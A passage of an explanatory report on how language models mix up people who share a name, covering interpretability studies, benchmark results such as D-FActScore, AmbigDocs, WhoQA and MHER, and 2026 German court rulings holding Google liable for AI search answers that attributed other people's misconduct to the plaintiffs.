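The first two look like confusion between people with similar names. In the other three, the representation seems to have kept the person's country and sport but not enough to identify the person, which might be what generic treatment looks like inside a model. In one failure in the sample, the basketball club Alba Berlin became the city of Berlin, which resembles the overlap between Madrid and Atlético de Madrid.

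This interpretation calls for caution. The names came from news stories, so the information about the sport in a representation could have come from the rest of the sentence rather than from stored knowledge. Some failures weren't mistakes about identity, such as when the scoring rejected "Yangon" for "Rangoon" and "John Major" for "Major". Morand and colleagues also decoded names by training a single vector that prompts the model to write them out, and a different method might recover more information.

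The model also has little need to store a complete name in one place when it can look back at the text. In another experiment, Morand and colleagues adjusted a random vector until it made the model produce a chosen name. This worked for almost any name of reasonable length, so a single vector can hold one, but models don't seem to use that capacity for most rare names. When Phi-2 could read a whole sentence about the mathematicians Gaston Julia and Mandelbrot, it produced "Mandelbrot" even from the representation of the word "latter".

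Retaining someone's name is also different from retaining facts about them. Averaging the representations of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover than using the last token alone, but made it harder to get from one entity to a related one, such as from a landmark to its country. A representation could therefore lose part of the accountant's name but keep what the model learned about her in training, or keep her full name and nothing else.

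### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* found "known" and "unknown" features inside models. These features respond to whether a model knows an entity rather than to which entity it is. The study looked for them in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, using basketball players, films, songs and cities. It counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. It left out the entities in between.

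The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. The leading "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown, an invented film called "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". Similar features appeared in Llama 3.1 8B.

Changing these features changed whether the models refused to answer. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Blocking the "unknown" direction entirely made refusals much rarer, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced them only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The interventions were also large, about twice the overall size of the representation they were added to, so they show more clearly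 what the features can do than how much they normally do.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, has a related mechanism. In conversations with a user, features that lead it to reply that it can't answer are active by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens them, while features for familiar entities suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it has no record of "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. Artificially activating the features for familiar entities makes it name a seemingly random sport for Batkin instead. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features isn't enough to make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, so these features explain only part of its behavior.

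A model can recognize a person's name but still give wrong facts about them. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That famous paper is a plausible answer for a typical deep learning researcher, but Karpathy didn't write it. Some of the model's features for familiar entities were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made it refuse to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't name a paper.

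If the surgeon's fame activates such features for the accountant too, the model may try to answer questions about her instead of refusing. Neither the Gemma experiments nor the Claude examples tested this with namesakes.

### Does sharing an "unknown" feature merge people?

If all unfamiliar people activate the same feature, that shows only that they have one thing in common, not that the model treats them as the same person. Two patients whose files are both marked "no previous records" can still have different names, addresses and symptoms.

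A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a representation has just three numbers, which stand for unfamiliarity, accounting and plumbing. An unfamiliar accountant is (10, 3, 0) and an unfamiliar plumber is (10, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers regardless of their length, is

(10 × 10 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) / (√109 × √109) = 100/109 ≈ 0.92

By this measure, the two people look almost identical. But a later layer that uses only the second and third numbers can tell them apart perfectly, because their similarity on those two numbers is 0. So a high overall similarity between two unfamiliar people is weak evidence that the model has merged them, unless we know which parts of the representation it later uses.

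Sharing the feature could still do harm in two ways. First, if the model retrieves facts by comparing whole representations, a similarity of 0.92 would cause the same kind of interference as a shared name. Second, the model might make little use of the differences between the accountant's representation and everyone else's. Some experimental evidence supports this. In Gemma, certain attention heads carry facts from the end of a name to the point where the model gives its answer, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention further, even to known names. If these heads attend less to the accountant's name, the answer would depend more on the rest of the question, such as the word "accountant", and could be generic.

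Two unfamiliar people can also have similar representations because the model has little information about either. If the only other information it has is that both are accountants, their names may be the only difference. Removing the "unknown" feature wouldn't help distinguish them then, but another fact in the context might.

Some overlap is also useful. Sakata and colleagues note that a model may benefit from representing painters, musicians and novelists similarly, because it can then apply what it has learned about artists to all of them. The accountant's assistant is likewise right to assume that she works with invoices, even if it is wrong about her busiest month.

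### Do separate concepts mean separate people?

Individual neurons provide some evidence that overlap between entities affects what a model recalls. In the list that Yona and colleagues published for Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, and suppressing it impaired the model's recall of both the city and the football club. The same was true of Japan and the Empire of Japan. Each pair shares part of the mechanism that the model uses to recall facts, although other parts must differ if the model can answer different questions about the two.

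The list is less informative about people. Only 26 of its 48 people had a neuron that passed the test. George VI, George Washington and George W. Bush have three different top neurons, but only George VI's passed. Other entries are just "David", "Paul" or "Peter", and the prompts used to find their neurons, such as "The origin of David", don't specify which David. The "David" neuron could represent one man or the name in general, so the list can't show whether namesakes have separate neurons.

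A debate about neurons in late 2026 might seem more reassuring. Many researchers had believed that networks save space by having single neurons respond to unrelated things. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they had misread the evidence. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) summarizes his claim that about 90% of neurons have one main function if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a similar conclusion by Anthropic researchers, that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to a representation at once.

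If that is right, a shared neuron is less likely to make a model confuse the accountant with something unrelated, such as a type of car. But this is little evidence about whether the model would confuse her with another accountant, since two accountants are closely related concepts. A neuron that responded to all accountants and nothing else would represent a single clear concept, but it wouldn't help the model tell one accountant from another.

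A model could still distinguish people by using many neurons together. Shone and Dunlap also report that facts are spread over many neurons, though one neuron could still be important for accessing them. Twenty independent yes-or-no properties could distinguish about a million people. But this works only if the model has the right values for each person, and even neurons that clearly distinguish people can't supply facts that were in neither the model's training text nor its context.

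Even strong evidence that a few neurons account for most of a model's computation could miss neurons that matter for recognizing the accountant. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons one Qwen model needs for each token. According to inneratom-ai, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the tested parts of the network raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. But text about any one obscure person makes up a tiny part of that average, so removing a neuron that mattered only for recognizing the accountant might not noticeably change it.

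## How often do models mix up people in what they write?

Researchers estimate how often models mix up people by asking them about people who share a name and checking the answers, since measurements inside a model don't show this. The rates they report range from zero, for recent commercial models given good evidence, to about one answer in five, for older or smaller models.

### A false biography made of true sentences

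In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) took 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list entities that share a name. On average, 4.6 people shared each name. For each name, a search tool fetched five short Wikipedia passages, often about more than one of those people, and five models each wrote a biography using only those passages.

In one of these biographies, Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but for two different men of that name. The one born in 1936 was a swimmer, and the one who died in 1970 was known for American football.

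A common automatic fact-check misses this. FActScore splits a text into short statements and checks each one against a reference such as Wikipedia:

FActScore = supported statements / all statements

The Hanley biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader with no outside knowledge would assume are about the same person. It then matches each group to one real person and counts a statement as supported only if that person's page supports it.

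Another biography begins with John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon who was born in Vancouver. It then includes attendance at Clapham Grammar School and a physics degree from Oxford, which belong to two other John Hemmings. Its FActScore is 100% and its D-FActScore is 71%. A biography with 14 statements, for example, would have a D-FActScore of about 71% if ten fit the explorer and four fit only his namesakes. The biography could have scored 100% on both measures if it had made clear that it described three men.

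The gap between the two scores is therefore the share of statements that are true of a namesake but not of the person the reader has in mind. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Gap in points | People a reader would identify | People described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
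| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama looks more accurate than Tulu on the first score and less accurate on the second. According to Chiang and Lee, Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at not mixing up the people.

An automatic version of D-FActScore, run on all 500 names, gave smaller gaps: 1.5 points for ChatGPT, 2.3 for Vicuna 7B, 5.7 for Tulu, 8.4 for Llama 2 70B and 8.6 for Llama 2 13B. Llama 2 70B did hardly any better than Llama 2 13B, though it is five times as large. The paper's abstract puts the gap for open models at over 10%, but only Llama 2 13B exceeds 10 points in any of the paper's results. The automatic version probably misses some mix-ups, since it found a gap of 8.9 points for Llama 2 13B on the biographies that annotators also scored, while the annotators found 16.4.

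These figures are shares of statements, so they don't show how many biographies contained a mix-up. One wrong death date in a biography of 20 statements lowers the score by only five percentage points, however badly it misleads the reader.

### Sorting documents about namesakes

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests short answers instead of biographies. Each of its 36,098 questions contains a name shared by several entities, which may be people, places, albums or anything else with a Wikipedia page. The model receives a document about each entity, and each document gives a different answer.

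One question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930, and GPT-4's answer included both men. Llama 2 7B's answer combined them into one senator who served from 1929 to 1930 and then again from 1829.

The researchers sorted the answers into five types. The table gives percentages for prompts without worked examples.

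| Type of answer | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete: every answer, with names | 39 | 33 | 27 | 13 | 7 |
| Partial: some answers, with names | 25 | 42 | 32 | 34 | 47 |
| Ambiguous: one answer, without saying whose | 12 | 4 | 15 | 23 | 19 |
| Merged: several answers, without saying whose | 21 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 20 |
| No answer | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

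GPT-4 gave the most complete answers, but it merged entities about as often as the other models did. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut its merged answers from 21% to 13% but made little difference to the other models' rates. The automatic rule used to count merged answers is fairly broad. It includes any answer that gives facts about two or more entities and doesn't say which entity at least one of those facts belongs to. Some of these answers may be carelessly worded rather than descriptions of different people as one person.

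Lee and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a model for giving an answer together with the entity it belongs to. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 when they received one document at a time, but only between 0.23 and 0.47 when they received all the documents together, so reading the documents was not the main difficulty.

Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Who*, built a similar test called WhoQA, with 5,152 questions about entities that have exactly the same name. George Washington's occupation, for example, could be president, inventor or jazz trombonist. Given one document at a time, Llama 3 70B answered 97.8% of the questions correctly, GPT-3.5 97.9% and Qwen1.5 72B 95.9%. Given documents about all the namesakes at once, their scores fell to 83.8%, 36.0% and 28.2%. Telling the models about the conflict and giving them examples in the prompt raised the scores to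 86.1%, 58.9% and 66.8%.

A model gets credit on WhoQA only if it lists every namesake's answer, so a low score doesn't measure how often it mixes people up. The researchers read up to 100 responses per model in which it had missed all the answers. GPT-3.5 declined to answer in 99% of them, often noting that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. That would be a good reply to the restaurant owner, but WhoQA counts it as a failure. Qwen1.5 72B declined in only 8% and often gave one entity's answer without mentioning the others.

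### Knowing both meanings and using the wrong one

The questions in AmbigDocs and WhoQA don't specify which entity the user means. In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) used questions that make this clear. They chose 49 names, such as Apple, Amazon and Boeing, that each refer to both a company and something else, and confirmed that six models could describe both. They then asked for a property that only one of the two has, such as a company's founding year or a person's date of birth.

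The models chose the right meaning 80% of the time when given only the name and the property, and 90.5% of the time when the question also specified the type, as in "company Apple". The average was about 85%. The researchers did not check whether the founding year or birth date was correct.

Each model also had a preferred meaning for each name, which the researchers identified by asking it to sort the names into groups. Given only the name, the models were right 85.4% of the time on questions about the preferred meaning and 74.5% on questions about the other. Specifying the type raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Even with the type specified, Mixtral answered a question about the date of birth of "a person Boeing" by saying that Boeing was a corporation and not a person.

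These outputs are evidence that a model can have separate information about two people and still use the wrong person's, which resembles knowledge overshadowing. But they don't show where in the model the error occurs.

Asking a model to check its own answer was not a reliable safeguard. Sedova and colleagues asked six models to confirm facts from their own earlier answers, and none confirmed them all. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, but gave that date as his date of birth in the same reply.

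### Newer models and conflicting documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested three newer models on 1,000 AmbigDocs questions. A response passed only if it included every correct answer and no wrong one. When given the documents, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.2%, GPT-4o mini 51.5% and Qwen2.5 72B 41.2%.

This rule can't distinguish merging two people from other failures. It fails a response that covers only one of two senators, even if that response is accurate. As defined, it would also pass a response that credits one Senator Grundy with both men's terms, because it doesn't require each answer to be matched to the right person. The scores therefore can't be compared with the complete answers in the original study, and they don't show whether newer models merge people less often.

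One existing remedy tested in the study groups documents that agree with one another and keeps the most reliable group. This makes sense when the other documents are wrong, but it cut GPT-4o mini's score on AmbigDocs from 51.5% to 15.0%. Documents about two women named Nora Halvik disagree because they describe different people, and a method that treats disagreement as error is likely to discard the documents about one of them.

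Wang and colleagues instead had a separate copy of the model read each document. The copies debated their answers, and a further step combined them into one response. This raised GPT-4o mini's score to 63.0% and also raised the other two models' scores. But even with this method, no model scored above 34.4% on a harder test that added false and irrelevant documents.

### Deciding whether two records describe one person

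The most recent models did much better on a test that asks about identity directly. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) created the MHER benchmark from 84 historical people of the Mongol world. Each question presents two mentions and asks whether they refer to the same person. The model can answer "same", "different" or "ambiguous". Names are a poor guide because one ruler can appear under forms with little in common, and two different people both appear as Oghul Qaimish.

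The models judged 108 pairs twice, first from the names alone and then with a short description for each mention. The descriptions gave details such as dates, family ties, offices and places, but didn't state whether the two mentions referred to the same person. The table shows percentages of all pairs, with "ambiguous" counted as unsure.

| Model | Names only: correct / unsure / wrong | With descriptions: correct / unsure / wrong |
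|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32 / 65 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 / 94 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 95 / 0 | 99 / 1 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20 / 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75 / 0 / 25 | 88 / 0 / 12 |

Five of the pairs were different people with identical names. Given only the names, the five models gave no correct answers in 25 attempts. Luna, Sol and Gemini were unsure every time, which is reasonable when the names are all a model has, so not all 25 answers merged two people. Qwen, a small open model, wrongly answered "same" for all five pairs. With the descriptions, the models answered 24 of the 25 correctly, and Sol was unsure about the remaining one.

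In all 13 of its errors with descriptions, Qwen merged two different people. It answered ten of these cases correctly when the researchers hid the names and left only the descriptions, so adding the names caused those ten errors. In four of the ten, Qwen pointed out conflicting details, such as roles or dates, in its written explanation but still answered "same". Its overall score was higher without the names (94% against 88%), though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

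Chen and Zhang also paired the names with descriptions of other people and told the models that they had done so. The GPT-5.6 models were unsure in 78% to 96% of cases. Gemini 3.7 Flash was unsure in only 3% to 6% and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. An assistant that finds the surgeon's papers while looking for the accountant is in a similar position, except that no one has told it the papers belong to someone else.

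MHER shows that the best current models can separate namesakes when someone asks them to and supplies enough information. A user who asks for a summary of Nora Halvik's career does neither, so the near-perfect scores don't show that the same models would notice when search results mix two women with that name.

Modern records can also be less clear than these descriptions. *Beyond coauthorship* (Choi, 2026) used two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, to look for duplicate author records in a database of transportation research. The audit covered 372 pairs of records with the same surname, the same first initial and at least two coauthors in common. Each model received both names, their usual journals, sample paper titles and the shared coauthors' surnames, then answered "same", "different" or "unsure".

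The models agreed on 157 pairs, or 42%, and in 96 of those both were unsure. Most of the disagreement came from Haiku being unsure more often, on 285 pairs compared with Sonnet's 111. They gave opposite answers ("same" and "different") on only 11 pairs. The 42% doesn't measure how often either model was right.

Both models confidently judged seven pairs of records to be the same person. Choi's manual review confirmed six. The seventh pair belonged to Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, two researchers with different Korean given names whose work is linked to the same laboratory. Both models were misled by shared colleagues, which are often good evidence that two records belong to one person. Seven pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, especially since Choi chose pairs that were hard to tell apart.

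A source can also merge people before a model reads it. Choi found that OpenAlex, the open catalog behind much of the database, had a record for "Long Chen" that combined several researchers and listed over 490 works and more than 120 institutions. Even an accurate model summary of this record would describe a person who doesn't exist.

### Errors from stored knowledge and from documents

The three models that Wang and colleagues tested on AmbigDocs scored 41.2% to 54.2% with documents and 1.0% to 4.3% without them. Without documents, the models tended to give a single namesake's answer, which fails the test even when it is true of that namesake, so the lower scores don't mean that stored knowledge produces many times as many mix-ups. Models relying on stored knowledge typically fail by choosing one person without mentioning the others, while documents about several people make it easier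 to blend them.

Fame also seems to matter more when a model relies on stored knowledge than when it works from retrieved passages. In Sedova and colleagues' tests, the meaning models preferred for a name correlated strongly with the number of views of that meaning's Wikipedia page. In Chiang and Lee's study, when a biography covered only one of several people in the retrieved passages, models chose the person with the most-viewed page 45% to 55% of the time, close to chance if there were two people to choose from.

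The number of documents can then have the same effect as fame. Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B questions with two correct answers. When they kept one supporting document for one answer and increased the number for the other from one to three, performance fell by up to 8%. A search for Nora Halvik that returned mostly pages about the surgeon would create the same imbalance.

None of these studies used the same scoring rule to measure how often models merge people when they have documents and when they don't, so they don't show whether documents make merging more or less common.

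### Are people harder to keep apart than organizations?

AmbigDocs and WhoQA include both people and organizations but don't report separate rates of merging for them. The closest comparison comes from ten names in Sedova and colleagues' study, including Ford, Disney and Boeing, that refer to both a person and a company. When sorting these names, all six models tended to treat them as companies. But they tended to answer questions about the person correctly when the person's page was more popular than the company's, as with Tesla and Versace. Popularity therefore explains the errors better than a general difficulty with people.

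Organizations may be more prone to the opposite error, in which a system treats one entity as two. Dasanaike (2026) writes in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* that software that matches database records by spelling typically does much worse on organizations and other entities than on people. A person's name usually stays similar from one source to the next, and a date of birth can help confirm the match, but a company may appear under an abbreviation or a translation of its name. This concerns matching software, though, not what chatbots write.

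### The missing rate for private individuals

None of the studies reported here measures how often models mix up private individuals in ordinary use. The names in these studies come from Wikipedia, well-known brands, historical sources and academic databases, and Nora Halvik, the accountant, is not in any of those sources.

Models may have more trouble identifying less-known people, but the evidence is indirect. *It's All About the Confidence* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B had to link names in historical music magazines to the right entities. Both exceeded 50% accuracy overall but did poorly on rarely mentioned entities. They may have chosen the wrong entity or found none. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, states that models often group rarely represented individuals together, but cites earlier work for this and does not test it.

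Ordinary use could be easier than the tests, because users often mention a person's job or town, which the test questions deliberately leave out. It could also be harder, because Chiang and Lee let the models see Wikipedia titles such as "Dick Hanley (swimmer)", which distinguish people with the same name, while a staff list with the accountant's name on it has no such label.

The test rates also apply only to names that several entities share. If, to use invented numbers, 5% of questions about private individuals involved a namesake the model could confuse them with, and it did so in 20% of those cases, it would mix people up in 1% of all such questions. The real numbers are unknown. Documented cases of false AI search summaries about real people show that such errors happen, but not what share of summaries are false.

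Public records of private individuals could help fill the gap. Dasanaike matched North Carolina voters whose addresses had changed against the records of one million voters, using only names and birth years. Voter numbers, which had stayed the same, showed which matches were right. One version of the test left out the correct record for one voter in five, so a method that always picked the closest namesake would lose points. A similar test of chatbots would need questions about real private individuals, reliable answers to check against, and some questions where the right response is that the model has no information about the person.

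## Who answers for a false statement caused by mistaken identity?

In 2026, two German courts ordered Google to stop showing AI-written answers that attributed other people's wrongdoing to the plaintiffs. Both orders are interim. The courts acted quickly on provisional evidence, and a full trial could still end differently. Two North American lawsuits over similar complaints left the public courts before any judge decided whether the allegations were true.

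### Two publishers and another firm's bills

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. Above the usual links, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. LG München I (2026), the official German text of the judgment that followed, reproduces the overview. It began with "yes" and said that Verlagshaus24 had a reputation for dubious business practices. It also connected the shop with subscription traps and with two other firms, Medienverlag 24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH.

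Six days later, another search produced an overview that gave "Medienverlag24" as a second name for the shop. It also included the claim that customers received unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

The publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the name GeraMond, asked the court for an injunction. The German publishers' and booksellers' association swore in a statement that the two companies had no connection with the other firms, and Google offered no substantial evidence to the contrary. The similar names make the error look like namesake merging, although the judges did not investigate how the system made it.

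Treating several firms as one also produced a new accusation. The first overview listed the firms' different names as evidence that a single company kept changing its name to make itself harder to identify.

Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about another business as their first source. That article did not mention the publishers at all.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through an online form. A search on February 10 still returned a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. Google's system could therefore tell the two apart at least some of the time, but that doesn't establish whether the original error came from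 the model's stored knowledge or from how it combined the search results.

### Whose words are they?

Google argued that it had only displayed information from other websites, and earlier German law gave that argument some support. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine must act against a linked page only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation. The internet would be hard to use without search engines, and they can't investigate every page they link to.

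Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided on May 28 that this reasoning did not cover the overviews. The overviews reworded the search results, organized them under new headings, and included advice on what victims of the supposed scam should do. They also contained claims found on none of the linked pages, which mattered more to the judges. Google had introduced the system and alone controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the text as Google's statement and held the company directly responsible for it.

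The court also considered how the older rule would affect the publishers. They could not sue the law firm that wrote the cited article, because it had written nothing about them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for a false statement that took some work to disprove. People also need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without AI summaries.

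Google also argued that customers really had complained about the publishers, and that no injunction was needed because its system no longer showed the disputed texts. The court replied that the statements could reappear, since Google had not signed a binding promise to stop showing them. Google also said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges said it hadn't explained why.

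The judges then went through the disputed claims one by one.

| Claim about the publishers | Fact or opinion? | Injunction? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have a reputation for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | Yes | It rested on a false link to other firms |
| They have connections with the other firms | Fact | Yes | The sworn statement contradicted it |
| They lure customers into subscription traps | Opinion | Yes | Customer reviews complained about service, not about unwitting subscriptions |
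| They bill people after phone calls that never took place | Fact | Yes, for the shop's owner | The source was about someone else |
| They keep demanding payment, change names, withhold digital content and ignore inquiries | Fact | Yes | Google had to prove these claims and did not |
| They work with a debt collector | Fact | No | It was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google |
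| They sell subscriptions and collect payments in a dubious way | Opinion | No | The court found no such statement in the overviews |

Mistaken identity explains only some of these claims. The story about phone calls came from the warning about another business, but the complaints about digital content and customer service resemble reviews of the publishers themselves that Google submitted as evidence. The court held that Google had to prove such damaging claims and that unverified reviews were not enough, but it did not establish that those customers were wrong.

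The reason in the last row is hard to follow. The first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends by describing a scam that sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way. This is almost the wording the publishers objected to, though grammatically it describes the scam, not the company.

The injunction is not limited to Germany, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google must also pay 80% of the court costs. The document is headed "Endurteil", or final judgment, but it concludes only the interim proceedings in that court. In June, Google announced plans to appeal. It described the errors as "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content*.

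Only days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court disagreed with it about whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement, and sided with Google. According to The Decoder, the Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. But LG Berlin II (2026) concerned a perfume company's complaint about trademarks and unfair competition in AI-generated content on imitation scents, and nobody in the case had been blamed for someone else's misconduct. The court did not have to decide who should protect a person from a false accusation that no source website had made.

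### Another professor's conviction

The Aachen Regional Court issued the second German order against Google on September 24, 2026. The order concerned AI Mode, a section of Google Search in which a language model writes longer answers. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor and senior physician at a university hospital until June. On August 28, a colleague told him that searching for his name with the German word for release from duties produced an answer that attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to him. All of these belonged to another former university professor.

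The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on September 15 also failed. The court then prohibited three versions of the text, less than four weeks after he first learned of it.

The judges had unusually good evidence that the answer was false. The doctor had given a sworn statement, and the court itself knew that the criminal case had involved someone else. It followed the Munich court in treating the answers as new statements for which Google was responsible. But Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, another law firm's account, notes that the court issued the order without first hearing Google. Google's objections could therefore still change the result.

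Neither account reports that the two professors have similar names. Their shared profession and the extra search word may have been enough to bring up the other man's history. The output clearly merges the two professors, but similar names may not be the cause.

### Whom do readers take the statement to be about?

Defamation law varies by country, but a claimant must generally show that a damaging statement about them reached someone else. Truth is usually a defense, and many legal systems also require some degree of fault, especially for damages. Mistaken identity complicates each of these issues, starting with whom the statement is about.

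In *Newstead v London Express Newspaper* (1940), the English Court of Appeal held that a true report about one man can defame another if reasonable readers take it to refer to him. The newspaper had reported that Harold Newstead, a 30-year-old man from Camberwell in London, had gone to prison for bigamy. This was true of a barman, but a hairdresser with the same name, also from Camberwell and about the same age, sued. He succeeded, though the jury assessed his damages at only one farthing, the smallest coin in use.

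This approach avoids much of the philosophical dispute over whom a confused statement refers to. If an answer about the accountant Nora Halvik includes the surgeon's malpractice case, the test is whether a reasonable reader would think the answer was about the accountant, and she doesn't have to show that the model "meant" her. American law has a similar rule, under which a statement concerns the person its recipient takes it to describe, as long as that understanding is correct or a reasonable mistake.

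An AI answer can make that identification easier than a newspaper report does, because the reader's question supplies part of the context. Someone who asks about "the accountant Nora Halvik" and receives a paragraph about malpractice has good reason to think it describes the accountant, even if the answer doesn't mention her profession or town.

In Munich, Google argued that the overviews did not affect the publishers in their own right, because the overviews did not name the parent company and mentioned the subsidiary only in parentheses. The court disagreed and found that both companies could be identified, even though the overview had spelled GeraMond as "GeraMont". A small difference in a name therefore doesn't necessarily protect the company that publishes the statement.

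As the tests of biographies showed, a series of true sentences can describe a person who doesn't exist. A defendant who shows that each sentence is true has not addressed the false claim that they are all about one person. The Munich judges applied this idea to opinions too. German law protects harsh and even unreasonable opinions, but the opinion about the publishers lost its protection because it rested on a supposed connection to other firms that proved false. The judges also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it and no person at Google held it.

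Looking at the whole answer can also help the defendant. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a September 2025 decision in a Frankfurt case where surgeons complained about a Google AI Overview on a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an incorrect overview, but rejected the claim because the overview as a whole was not false.

### What difference do a warning and a link make?

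The German claim for an injunction requires only that Google caused the violation, not that anyone there was at fault. Claims for damages are usually harder to win. In the United States, a private person generally has to show at least negligence, and a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Nobody at Google reads an overview before a user does, so it is hard to show that an employee knew a particular sentence was false when it first appeared.

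But once Google has received a letter of complaint that identifies the mistake and names the person the facts are really about, it can no longer claim not to know. The Munich court left open whether Google had to check a statement before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice. The judges in Aachen also relied on the fact that Google knew about the error and had refused to act.

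Both courts thought Google could have checked the disputed statements. The Munich judges suggested comparing an overview with its sources, which would have been easy in that case because the main source never mentioned the publishers. Like ordinary fact-checking, this comparison would be less reliable for people with exactly the same name.

Requiring support from a linked source would also remove many correct answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports an analysis by Oumi, an AI startup, of overviews written by Gemini 3. It found that 91% of the answers were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones, so about 51% of all answers (0.91 × 0.56) were correct but unsupported. This gives some support to Google's concern about checking everything in advance, but it is a weaker argument against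 checking one damaging statement after the person concerned has explained the error.

The Aachen court proposed a different check. It thought Google's own AI would have recognized the mistake if Google had presented it with the doctor's objections. That may be true in his case, but the tests of company and personal names showed that a model's review of its own answer is not a dependable safeguard. A system that accepted every objection would also let the professor who was actually convicted remove the conviction from answers about himself, so the provider needs evidence of which person the record belongs to.

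Google's other main defense was that users know not to trust AI blindly and can open the links. The Munich court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. People often read a headline without the article, so German law holds the publisher responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own. The overviews gave complete answers, with no indication that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

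A Georgia court accepted a version of this defense in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the chatbot falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had not believed the accusation and soon established that it was false. The judge also found no evidence of negligence or of damage to Walters. Unlike the German interim orders, the decision settled the case in the trial court, but the facts were more favorable to OpenAI because one skeptical reader had seen the claim, whereas Google showed its overviews to anyone who ran the search.

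Telling users to check a model's statements also helps less when the error comes from mistaken identity, because a user may find a real court report about the namesake and become more convinced that the false statement is true.

### Allegations that no court decided

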